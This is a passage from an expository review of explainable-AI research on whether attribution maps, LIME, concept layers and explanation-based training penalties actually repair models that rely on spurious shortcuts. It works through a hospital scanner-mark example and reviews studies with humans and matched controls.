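A developer can also make a model look more reasonable without improving it. Suppose the hospital model returned only a label, +1 for disease and −1 for no disease, instead of the score *a* + 2*b*. Its predictions would stay the same, but a tiny change in *b* would never change the label, so the gradient for the scanner mark would drop from 2 to zero and a gradient map would no longer highlight the mark.

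In *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, Gupta and Narayanan (2024) found that most of the "model improvement" research they reviewed aims to make models more interpretable, and a smaller part aims to make them work better on new data. Making a model more interpretable may be worthwhile, but it counts as a repair only if a named measure of performance goes up.

### Hard cases

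Suppose the second hospital uses the model *a* + 2*b*, and a supplier offers one that uses only *a*. The staff read attributions for both models and switch to the supplier's. The switch is a repair because it raises the deployed system's accuracy from 50% to 80%, even though neither model has changed. If the hospital had not yet deployed either model, the explanations would have helped with selection, not repair. Ribeiro and colleagues gave people this selection task in one of their LIME experiments. In both situations, testing the models on fifty diagnosed patients would probably have led to the same choice.

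Now suppose the hospital keeps its old model but withholds the prediction whenever the attributions for *a* and *b* have opposite signs, which happens for half the patients. The model's accuracy on the cases it answers rises from 50% to 80%, but it gives 40 correct answers per 100 patients instead of 50. Whether this is a repair depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a correct answer scores one point, a wrong one loses *c* points and a withheld one scores zero, the total per 100 patients goes from 50 − 50*c* to 40 − 10*c*. Withholding is better if *c* is more than a quarter. If a doctor handles the withheld cases, the combined accuracy may rise further, but part of that gain comes from the doctor.

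A second model can learn to predict which answers are likely to be wrong, so that the system can withhold them. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) describes a "calibrator" that uses a text and the attributions for its words to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) applies a similar idea to single steps in a language model's reasoning. For each step, the method builds a graph of how features inside the model influenced one another, then trains a classifier on numerical measures of the graph's structure to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

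Such a predictor is only a monitor until the system does something with the flagged answers. When there are only two possible answers, the system can reverse the flagged ones. The predictions that the second hospital withheld are right only 20% of the time, so reversing them makes them right 80% of the time, and the system reaches 80% accuracy on all patients without withholding anything. This makes it equivalent to the model that ignores the scanner mark. When there are a thousand possible labels, or the answer is a step in a proof, knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal the right one. The predictor also needs new labels, because it learns from answers marked right or wrong. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* therefore compares its calibrators with baselines that don't use explanations.

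Pruning removes parts of a network to make it smaller. Samek describes using attribution to cut down a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object until it only tells cats from dogs, using just ten example images per class. If accuracy on cats and dogs stays the same, the gain is that the network needs less computation. Samek lists "performance", meaning better test results, separately from "efficiency", meaning savings such as faster answers. Pruning can still be a repair if the part it removes was lowering accuracy. Setting the weight of the scanner mark to zero is a kind of pruning, and it raised accuracy at the second hospital for this reason.

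In the last hard case, a radiologist corrects the value of "bone spur" in a concept bottleneck model. Her correction changes the grade for that patient but doesn't repair the model, which will make the same mistake on the next film with the same artefact. Any gain comes from what she saw correctly in the image and the model got wrong. Comparing her with a radiologist who can only overrule the final grade could show how much the concept layer contributes. Language models with a concept layer allow similar corrections.

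### What explanation-based methods change

Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Explaining*, surveyed methods that use explanations to improve models and classified them by what each method alters. Applied to the scanner mark, their five categories would look like this:

- Data: add training films on which the mark doesn't match the diagnosis.
- Intermediate features: find the activations that encode the mark and suppress them.
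- Loss: add a penalty during training when the prediction is sensitive to the mark, as Ross and colleagues did.
- Gradients: scale down the training updates that would make the model rely more on the mark.
- The model itself: remove the units that respond to the mark.

In all five, someone has to know that the mark is irrelevant. Other methods in the same categories use explanations automatically, without this knowledge. The classification therefore shows where a method intervenes but not where its information comes from, and a reader needs to know both to judge what the explanation contributed.

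Weber and colleagues conclude that explanations can bring significant benefits, including for properties that are hard to quantify. But a property has to be measurable to count towards a repair, so some of what they call improvement isn't repair by this definition. They also caution that success varies with the model, the dataset and the explanation method, among other factors. A gain on one set of images is therefore weak evidence for a gain on another, and a failure is hard to interpret because a different attribution method might have found the fault.

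### Judging interpretability by the decisions it enables

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, proposes a broader test than repair. It would judge interpretability research by the decisions it enables outside the field, such as a doctor's decision to overrule a model or a regulator's decision to require an audit. The paper rates work on two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that it "could inform safety research" up to exact instructions. *Validation* is how good the evidence is that the action helps. A study that gives detailed instructions nobody has tried would be strong on concreteness but weak on validation.

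Many researchers don't meet this standard even when they aim for it. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% had at least one reviewer who flagged them as not actionable enough.

Orgad and colleagues answer several objections, including one from David Bau, an interpretability researcher who argues for curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. They agree that such work has value and say they only want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible. One of their own examples supports Bau. A 2021 study described part of a language model as a key-value memory, without recommending any action, and later helped inspire methods for editing the facts stored in models.

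Another objection is that only safety matters, and that improving performance is itself a problem because the same insight could make dangerous systems more capable. Orgad and colleagues prefer a framework that includes both safety and performance. This disagreement over which improvements are desirable doesn't affect whether an explanation can produce one.

The most important objection for repair comes from practitioners, who want decisive evidence that interpretability works better than the alternatives for little extra effort. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack this evidence, but reply that the field is young and the models it studies are only about five years old. This defence is reasonable for work on large language models but weaker for attribution on ordinary classifiers, since Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME in 2016. Researchers also often compare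 interpretability methods only with each other. Orgad and colleagues more usefully propose measuring how much a method adds over simpler options, such as rewording the prompt or fine-tuning (training the model a little further on chosen examples).

### The matched control

A simpler option may use more labels than the explanation-based method, or fewer, and then the comparison isn't fair. A matched control gets the same labels, annotations and computing effort but no explanation. The gain that the explanation deserves credit for is

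$$M(S_{\text{explanation}}; D) - M(S_{\text{control}}; D)$$

and not the improvement over the original system.

How much credit an explanation gets for a repair depends on what other information is available. Suppose two teams at the second hospital both know that scanner marks are meaningless, but only one sees attributions. If each team has fifty diagnosed patients, both can reach 80%, so the explanation gets no credit for the 30-point improvement. If neither has any diagnoses and only the team with attributions finds the fault, the explanation gets credit for all 30 points.

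Many published gains lack this comparison. *XAI-Enhanced Semantic Segmentation Models for Visual Quality Inspection* (Clement, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that outlines cables and pylons in photographs of power lines. An expert studied attribution maps, then enlarged the training outlines of thin objects and added outlines for things the model confused with cables, such as road markings. After retraining, the average overlap between the model's outlines and the correct ones rose from 83.94% to 84.72%, with almost all of the gain on cables. But Clement and colleagues compared the retrained model only with the original, and an expert who had looked at the model's mistakes without the maps might have made the same corrections. They also don't state whether the test images kept their original outlines, which matters because thicker outlines are easier to overlap.

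Automatic methods need a control too. In *IMPACTX*, Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025) added a second branch to an image classifier and trained it to reproduce attribution maps. They report higher accuracy on all three datasets they tried. Their baseline was the same system without the second branch, which is nearly a full copy of the classifier, so the improved system was also much larger. A matched control would keep the extra branch but train it on uninformative targets, such as maps from other images.

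The comparison by You and colleagues has a similar gap. One of their 16 methods, HUDD, groups a model's failures by the similarity of their internal heat maps and retrains the model on images like the typical failure in each group. It was among the three best methods for accuracy on four of the five datasets. None of the other 15 methods retrains on the same number of randomly chosen images, so the result doesn't show whether the heat maps helped or whether any extra images would have worked as well.

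When people make the repair, the control group should also get the same amount of time and number of attempts. Nakagawa and colleagues tried 66 combinations of settings, and trying that many is likely to produce some that look good by luck. A second control group could receive a sham explanation, like the randomly highlighted words in the hotel-review experiment.

Sometimes both groups will end up with equally accurate models, but the group with explanations will have needed fewer labels or less time. If attributions reveal the scanner mark in an hour, while the other team has to wait for fifty diagnoses, the explanation has made the repair faster without making the final model more accurate, and patients at the second hospital get the better model sooner.

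## People using explanations to find faults, fix models and overrule them

Attribution maps can help someone discover that a model relies on a scanner mark, but only if that person notices the mark and knows it shouldn't matter. Researchers have tested whether people can find such faults, repair the model, or reject its answer in a single case without changing the model. People have done best at removing faults that are obvious once seen. They have done much worse at spotting faults they didn't expect and at deciding when to overrule the model.

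### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course then saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image that counted towards the prediction, and answered the same questions.

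Before seeing the explanations, 12 of the 27 mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using, and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

All the students answered twice, so some of the 13 who changed their minds may have benefited from a second look at the photographs. A group that looked twice without explanations would have measured this effect. A second look is unlikely to account for all of so large a rise, but the fault was also easy to spot. Snow fills much of the picture, the students saw a case where it led to a wrong prediction, and everyone knows that snow isn't part of a wolf. Nearly half of the students had suspected the fault from the predictions alone.

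### Shortcuts that people did not expect

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested a harder case. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

To create such models, they used X-rays of hands (to judge bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set they planted a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. For example, the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty carried the tag "MGH".

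They also checked whether the models had learned the shortcut. They added the signal to images that a model had assigned to other classes, and counted how often the model switched to the class paired with the signal. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every class and all three signals.

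They then compared explanations in three ways:

- *Known signal.* How closely does the faulty model's explanation of an image with the signal match an ideal one that highlights only the signal? A high score is good.
- *Cause for concern.* How similar are the faulty and normal models' explanations of images without the signal? A high score is bad, because an engineer who looks only at such images will get no warning.
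- *False alarm.* How similar are the two models' explanations of images with the signal? A high score is bad here too, because the normal model then looks faulty.

The study measured the similarity of attribution maps on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones close to zero. It treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

The maps highlighted the tag when the image contained one and the model relied on it. They were much worse at showing the blur, where the known-signal scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. The false alarms are more troubling, because Adebayo and colleagues found that the *normal* model's maps often matched the ideal explanation of the faulty model nearly as closely as the faulty model's own maps did. The table gives the results for the tag with four gradient-based attribution methods.

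| Attribution method | Hands: model relies on tag | Hands: model ignores tag | Dogs: model relies on tag | Dogs: model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, plain gradients highlighted the tag slightly more clearly when the model ignored it than when the model relied on it. A highlighted tag would therefore give an engineer little reason to conclude that the model was using it.

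The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. For the tag shortcut, three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. The faulty and normal models' maps therefore differed, even on images without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps still don't reveal an unknown shortcut. They may well be right, since an engineer can't tell from a difference between two maps which model is faulty, and usually has only one model to look at. But the scores don't measure what a person would notice.

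The other two types of explanation depended even more on the user knowing what to look for. The concept method can test only concepts that the user has chosen and collected examples of. It flagged the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, but missed the blur even then. Its scores for legitimate concepts, such as the wrist, did not indicate a problem. Training-example influence returned tagged training images when someone asked about a tagged image, so the user had to pick the right image first.

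Adebayo and colleagues then ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only predictions, and others also saw one of the three types of explanation. One group heard in advance that the model might rely on a spurious signal, while the blind group did not.

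Without the warning, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among people who saw any of the explanations. With the warning, the median was still 4 for predictions alone and 3 for attribution maps and training examples, but fell to 2 for the concept method. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rejected the faulty model only when they had both the warning and the concept method.

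This is a fair summary of whether people would have kept the model out of use, but it slightly understates the effect of the explanations, which made people more doubtful than predictions alone did. Some of that doubt was indiscriminate, since people who saw influential training examples also gave the normal model a median of 3.

If an engineer already suspects the tag, the paper recommends computing attributions for images that contain it. She could also paste the tag onto other images and count how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to check their own models. That test measures the model's reliance on the tag directly, without an explanation. An explanation would be more valuable for finding a shortcut she doesn't suspect, but explanations did worst in that case.

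### A reply from a trained detector

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more evidence of shortcuts than people can see. They first criticised the earlier measures for having no clear zero point. On their simple test images, a perfect heat map scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, and a heat map of pure noise scored 0.965.

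Cardozo and colleagues' alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model behind it relies on a shortcut. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% means that it learned nothing from the explanations. For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe and noise across the image), they trained 100 models that relied on the signal and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each kind.

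Given attribution maps, the detector was 98.7% to 100% accurate on computer-generated pictures of coloured solid shapes and 72% to 83% accurate on flat shapes. Across the two sets of pictures, it was 68% to 89% accurate with influential training examples and 57% to 74% accurate with extracted concepts. With maps of the solid shapes, it remained at least 98% accurate even on images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would reveal the fault to a person.

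The result fits the idea of usable information, since the detector can extract information from the maps that a human reader can't. It doesn't show that explanations reveal *unknown* shortcuts, though the paper's subtitle suggests that some may. The detector learned from 140 models already labelled with the right answer for one particular signal. A developer who could assemble that training set would already know about the signal and could test for it by adding it to images. A detector trained on squares and stripes would be much more useful if it also recognised a model that relied on blur, but Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate detector for each signal and report no such test.

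### Deleting words from a newsgroup classifier

Finding a fault helps repair a model only if someone can then remove the fault. The best-known demonstration uses a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to sort newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. The version with many unreliable words removed by hand was about 5 percentage points less accurate on held-back posts but about 12 points more accurate on new web pages.

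They first tested whether people could tell which of these two versions was better. They recruited paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 100 for each condition, who knew the basics about religion but weren't experts in machine learning. Each worker compared the two classifiers' explanations side by side on six posts, with up to six words highlighted in each, and picked the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, even though the worse classifier was more accurate on the held-back posts.

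The workers chose best when an algorithm selected the six posts to cover as many of the influential words as possible. No group worked without explanations. A developer with labelled web pages could have made the same choice by counting errors, but by a rough calculation she would have needed more than a hundred pages to distinguish a gap of 12 points from chance.

In the next experiment, workers did the cleaning, starting from the worse classifier. Ten workers each saw ten posts with ten highlighted words per post, and marked the words that the classifier shouldn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues deleted each worker's words from the training data and retrained, which produced ten new classifiers. Five new workers then repeated the process on each of these, producing 50 classifiers, and five more did so on each of the 50, producing 250. None of the workers knew that the web pages existed.

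Average accuracy on the web pages rose over the three rounds. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so each classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work. When the algorithm chose the posts, workers removed an average of 200 words, compared with 157 when the posts were random, and the resulting classifiers were more accurate. Workers largely agreed on which words to remove. At least half of them selected 174 of the 200 words, and all of them selected 68.

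The new information in this repair was the workers' knowledge of which words relate to religion. The training data couldn't supply it, because "Posting" really did predict atheism in those posts. LIME narrowed a vocabulary of thousands of words so that each worker judged at most a hundred.

Ribeiro and colleagues had no control group that deleted words without seeing explanations, and the result from such a group would depend on what it saw instead. It could have been given the same posts and the same 3.6 minutes, but with highlights on words that occurred much more often in one class than in the other. "Posting" would have been high on that list, since nearly all the training posts that contained it were about atheism. If this group's classifiers had done as well on the web pages as those of the group that saw LIME's explanations, then people's knowledge of religion and a word count would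 have been enough. If they had done worse, LIME would have helped by showing which of the many unevenly distributed words the classifier used.

Both groups saw LIME's explanations, so comparing chosen posts with random ones doesn't show how people would have done with nothing highlighted. They might have done badly. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on the same newsgroup data in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes and still didn't notice the problem. The comparison also doesn't show whether a smaller vocabulary helps by itself, which deleting 200 random words could have tested.

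### Switching off learned features

Deleting words works for a classifier whose inputs are individual words. A neural network combines words into learned features, so a person who wants to remove a feature has to find out what it responds to. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) introduced a way for crowd workers to do this.

Their networks turned each text into 30 numbers, the learned features, which a final layer then weighted to choose a class. For each feature, they traced its value back to the words that had produced it in the training texts, and drew the most influential phrases as a word cloud. Ten workers looked at each cloud and said which class, if any, it suggested. If the majority disagreed with the way the final layer used the feature, the feature was a candidate for removal. In symbols, the repaired network computes

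$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl((W \odot Q)\,f + b\bigr)$$

where *f* holds the 30 features, *W* and *b* are the final layer's parameters, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. *Q* is a grid of ones the same size as *W*, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. Setting a column of *Q* to zero switches one feature off. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then retrained the final layer on the original data.

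In a preliminary test, researchers had workers rate every feature of a network that judged restaurant reviews, then sorted the features into the best ten, the middle ten and the worst ten. Switching off the worst ten slightly improved the network's results. Switching off the middle ten made them worse, and switching off the best ten made them worse still. Since each group had the same number of features, the difference must come from which features the workers' ratings put in each group. On product reviews, though, switching off even the worst ten made results slightly worse.

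They also tried FIND on the newsgroup posts and tested it on the web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected. Based on workers' votes, they disabled an average of about 14 of the 30 features. The F1 score, which combines the share of a class's cases that the model identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. Many of the phrases the network associated with atheism were the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider.

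As in the LIME experiment, a small loss on the original data came with a larger gain elsewhere. Both experiments also lacked some controls. This one did not test a model with 14 randomly chosen features switched off, or one with its final layer retrained and every feature left on. A sentiment classifier trained on clothing reviews had no such obvious fault. Workers removed six of its features, and the gain on other kinds of review was smaller.

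In experiments on gender bias, the results depended heavily on how people acted on the explanations. One network read short biographies and predicted whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse. Workers' votes reduced the gap between the sexes from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives. In a network that detected abusive language, the same procedure increased gender bias on both the network's own test data and a second dataset.

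Many of that network's features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers had left these switched on. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then had one annotator switch off every feature that involved gendered words, even if it also detected abuse. This reduced bias on nearly every measure but lowered F1 by 4% on one dataset and 1% on the other. Both rounds used the same word clouds, but the second replaced the crowd's majority vote with a single annotator following a stricter rule.

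FIND's networks were also small enough for people to inspect every feature. BERT-base, a language model from 2018, already had 768 features at the corresponding point.

### What the debugging studies compare

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveyed 15 studies that used human feedback on explanations to correct language models. Nine used post-hoc explanations, and the other six used models simple enough to interpret directly. Four of the 15 simulated the human feedback with a program. Eleven of the 15 studies used the feedback to improve the training data, mostly by correcting labels or adding examples. A few used it to steer the training process.

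The faults in these studies were often easy to fix. The survey repeats a criticism that developers could have removed many of the planted or natural artefacts by simple steps such as deleting punctuation and names from the text. Doing so before training would have dealt with much of the problem in the newsgroup data that five of the studies used. The survey also cites evidence that feedback brings only minor improvements when a model is already reasonably good.

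Most of the studies compared a model before and after correction, or compared several versions of one method. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni mention two that compared correction with ordinary labelling. The first gave people equal time for both tasks, and the second measured how long each task took to produce the same improvement. Only the second tested post-hoc explanations, because the first used a simple word-counting model whose weights people could read and edit.

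A developer with a limited budget would want to compare marking words with labelling more data. In the 11 minutes that workers spent marking words for the newsgroup classifier, they might have labelled a few dozen web pages from the setting where the classifier was failing. Marking words may still be the better use of the time, since one mark corrects every post that contains the word, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that.

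According to the survey, people giving feedback on a model tend to correct only the few features that surprise them most, and those without training are poor at adjusting numerical weights. Corrections that each fix one prediction can together make the model worse overall. The survey found no wide use of these methods outside research and attributes this to the difficulty of setting them up.

### Overruling a model that stays the same

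A doctor who can't change a model can still reject its answer. Suppose the model answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability *p*. The doctor overrules a share *w* of its wrong answers and a share *r* of its right ones. Together they are right with probability

$$p(1 - r) + (1 - p)\,w$$

which is higher than *p* only if *w*/*r* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). With a model that is right 90% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one.

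An explanation has to make a doctor more selective about when she overrules a model, not just more trusting of it. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and she overrules half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. Together they are right 82% of the time. If an explanation leads her to overrule both right and wrong answers half as often, their accuracy drops to 81%. If it halves only how often she overrules right answers, their accuracy rises to 86%.

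An experiment needs a group that sees predictions without explanations to measure what the explanations add. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* describes an experiment without such a group. Twenty physicians judged real lung cancer cases, first unaided and then with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. Their accuracy in predicting whether treatment would control the disease rose from 57% to 65%. Because they saw the predictions and explanations together, the eight-point gain could have come from either.

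Experiments that separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction suggest that explanations add little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles. People performed better with explained AI than with no AI, but only slightly better than with unexplained AI, in a comparison that covered 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller than the average. The type of explanation (attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

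An average can hide cases where explanations help and cases where they harm. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed experiments with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count ignores the size of each study and each effect, but the review also found a likely reason for the mixed results. Explanations made clinicians more willing to accept correct advice in two studies and more likely to follow wrong advice in three.

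Those explanations lowered *r* in the formula in some experiments and *w* in others. Earlier work had suggested that explanations often change neither by much. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people who had no AI, people who saw its predictions and people who also saw explanations. Predictions tended to raise accuracy, but the study found no conclusive evidence that explanations raised it further. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and explanations did not significantly affect this ability.

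More fluent explanations don't seem to solve the problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model. Of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The rate was similar among people who read a neutral explanation, and lower in the two groups whose explanations were written to be slightly or highly persuasive. The analysis was exploratory, and some of the 24 may have been lucky, but it doesn't support the idea that more convincing explanations lead to better decisions.

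Explanations look more helpful when people are bad at the task. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that people judging such reviews without help were right only 51.1% of the time. People who are close to guessing lose little accuracy by following a better model, so anything that draws attention to the model's advice can raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognise the model's mistakes.

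*Beyond AI advice* also reanalysed data from expert dermatologists, who did no better with explained advice than with plain advice. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points when people and the AI instead judged each case independently and a fixed rule combined their answers. This arrangement was more accurate in 11 of the 16 sets of results with explained AI. It did worse on the hotel reviews, where the human judgements contained almost no information to combine.

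Two experiments described in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) suggest that people may need information about the case more than information about the model. In one, professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases. Their decisions were no better with LIME, SHAP or a third explanation method than with the model's score alone.

The second experiment simulated matching a submitted paper to a suitable reviewer. Most participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods found them helpful, but this group made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. Chen, Talwalkar and their collaborators then highlighted passages that were similar in the two documents, whether or not the model had used them. People who saw those highlights did better than both other groups.

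## Building knowledge into training

Crowd workers improved the newsgroup classifier by deleting unreliable words from its training data. This works when the inputs are words and a few of them cause the fault. Developers can also build human knowledge into training in other ways, many of which don't involve explanations.

### Where knowledge can enter

*Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) sorts these methods by where the knowledge enters: the training data, the range of functions the model can represent, the learning algorithm, or a final check on the output. Only the first three change what the model learns.

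A developer can build knowledge into training by adding examples that the original data lacked. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for groups that are rare in the training images. Suppose 3% of the people in a set of portraits have red hair, and a lipstick detector is right for 60% of them, compared with 85% of people overall. SafeFix edits other training portraits to make the hair red and keeps their labels. A second model checks that the edit worked and that the label is still correct, and the developer retrains the detector on the old and new images together.

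Knowledge can also shape the architecture. Beckh and colleagues describe a network for biological data in which each neuron stands for a gene or a known category of gene function. The connections follow influences that biologists have established, so the network can't learn a rule that needs any other connection.

A third option is to add a term to the training objective that discourages unwanted rules. Ross and colleagues, for example, introduced an explanation constraint that penalises a model for relying on features that someone has marked as irrelevant.

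A knowledge graph can be used at any of these stages. Gaur and colleagues distinguish "shallow" from "deep" infusion. As a shallow example, they added concepts from an ontology of drug abuse to the vocabulary of the language model BERT. They then used the model to study news coverage during the COVID-19 pandemic, because labelling millions of articles by hand was impractical. Deep infusion works on the hidden layers. One version measures how far the concepts in a layer are from the relevant part of the graph and adjusts the layer to reduce that distance.

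A developer can choose the gene network and the ontology before training starts, so neither requires an explanation of a trained model. SafeFix starts from a trained model's mistakes, but it finds them by counting errors for each hair colour or facial expression. If such methods raise accuracy, they show that outside knowledge is useful, which few people doubt. An explanation can help by showing someone which knowledge is missing, or by giving the training objective something to penalise.

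### Right for the right reasons

Ross and colleagues start from a mask *A*, a table with a row for each training example and a column for each input feature. An entry is 1 if someone marked that feature as irrelevant for that example, and 0 otherwise. In their experiment on handwritten digits with misleading grey swatches, the ones mark the 16 pixels of the swatch. An example that nobody annotated gets a row of zeros, and the model trains on it in the usual way.

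The network then minimises

$$C + \lambda_1 R + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad \text{with}\quad R = \sum_{n}\sum_{d} A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^{2}$$

*C* is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which is small when the predicted probability of the correct class is close to 1. *R* penalizes wrong reasons. *s*ₙ is the sum of the log probabilities that the network gives to all the classes for example *n*, and the gradient is how fast that sum changes with feature *d*. The formula squares each gradient and multiplies it by the mask, so only marked features add to the penalty. The last term, weight decay, discourages large parameters.

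The two-hospital example shows why this changes the decision rule. Suppose the model turns the score *w*ₐ*a* + *w*_b*b* into a probability *p* of disease, and someone flags the scanner mark *b* as irrelevant. The penalty for each patient is then λ₁(1 − 2*p*)²*w*_b². Without the penalty, training at the first hospital gives weights of about 1.39 for *a* and 2.94 for *b*, with an average cross-entropy of 0.16. If λ₁ is large enough, the total loss is lowest with *w*_b close to zero and *w*ₐ still about 1.39. Cross-entropy rises to 0.50, and accuracy is 80% at both hospitals. Training on the labels alone would never choose those weights, because the scanner mark helps predict the first hospital's labels.

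The logarithm also helps the penalty work when the model is confident. The gradient of the probability itself is *p*(1 − *p*)*w*_b, which is then nearly zero, so penalizing it would hardly affect a confident model that relied on the mark. The gradient with logarithms stays close to *w*_b in size, and Ross and colleagues found that this version performed best in practice.

λ₁ is hard to choose using validation data, because they usually contain the same shortcut as the training data, so the network would score best on them with no penalty. The paper recommends raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large, which in most of its experiments meant 1,000. A value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but with a much larger one the penalty outweighed the labels and the network did no better than guessing.

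On Decoy MNIST, the digits with swatches, masking the swatches in every training image raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits. The correction sacrificed much less predictive power here than in the hospital example because a digit's shape is almost as good a guide to its label as the swatch. When the legitimate features are weak, a penalty can remove the shortcut, but the model has no equally good features to use instead.

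The second test, Iris-Cancer, joined two unrelated datasets. Each of its 100 rows combined 30 measurements of a breast tumour with 4 measurements of an iris flower, matched so that the species of flower predicted the diagnosis. Over 350 random splits, the network averaged 92% accuracy, and 81% when the test rows lacked the flower measurements. When those four columns were masked in training, the network recovered the original accuracy and did almost equally well with and without them.

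Both faults can be fixed more simply, by deleting four columns from Iris-Cancer and blanking out the corners of the images where the swatches appear. This takes no more knowledge than writing the masks. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty because human annotations may be imprecise, and a soft penalty does less damage than deletion if a mark is wrong. That is sensible, but their masks in these two experiments were exactly right, so the results don't test it.

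The gradient in the objective isn't strictly a post-hoc explanation either, since training recalculates it as the model changes. A post-hoc explanation would be used earlier, when someone decides what to mark. On the digits, LIME and gradients both revealed the swatches. On Iris-Cancer, LIME identified only one important feature, from the tumour data, so a person relying on it would not have known to mark the flower data.

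### What the annotations cost

Ross and colleagues measured how much annotation was needed on synthetic images, five pixels by five, that either of two rules could classify perfectly. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The network learned the corner rule every time, whatever the random seed.

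Masking the corners made the network switch to the other rule, but this took around 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset. When every small batch of training data included some of the annotated examples, 50 were enough. With intermediate numbers of annotated examples, the network often learned a mixture of the two rules.

More informative masks also reduced the number of labels needed. With every pixel except the corners masked, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. But that mask practically gives the network the answer. Masking only the corners, which rules out one shortcut and leaves the network to find the other rule, lowered accuracy until there was enough data.

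### Finding other rules without annotations

If nobody knows which features are irrelevant, the masks can come from the network's own explanations. Ross and colleagues train a first network normally and find the features with the largest gradients, typically those with gradients at least 67% as large as the maximum. They mask these features and train a second network, which has to predict the labels another way. They then mask the features that either network relied on and train a third, and so on, stopping when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change.

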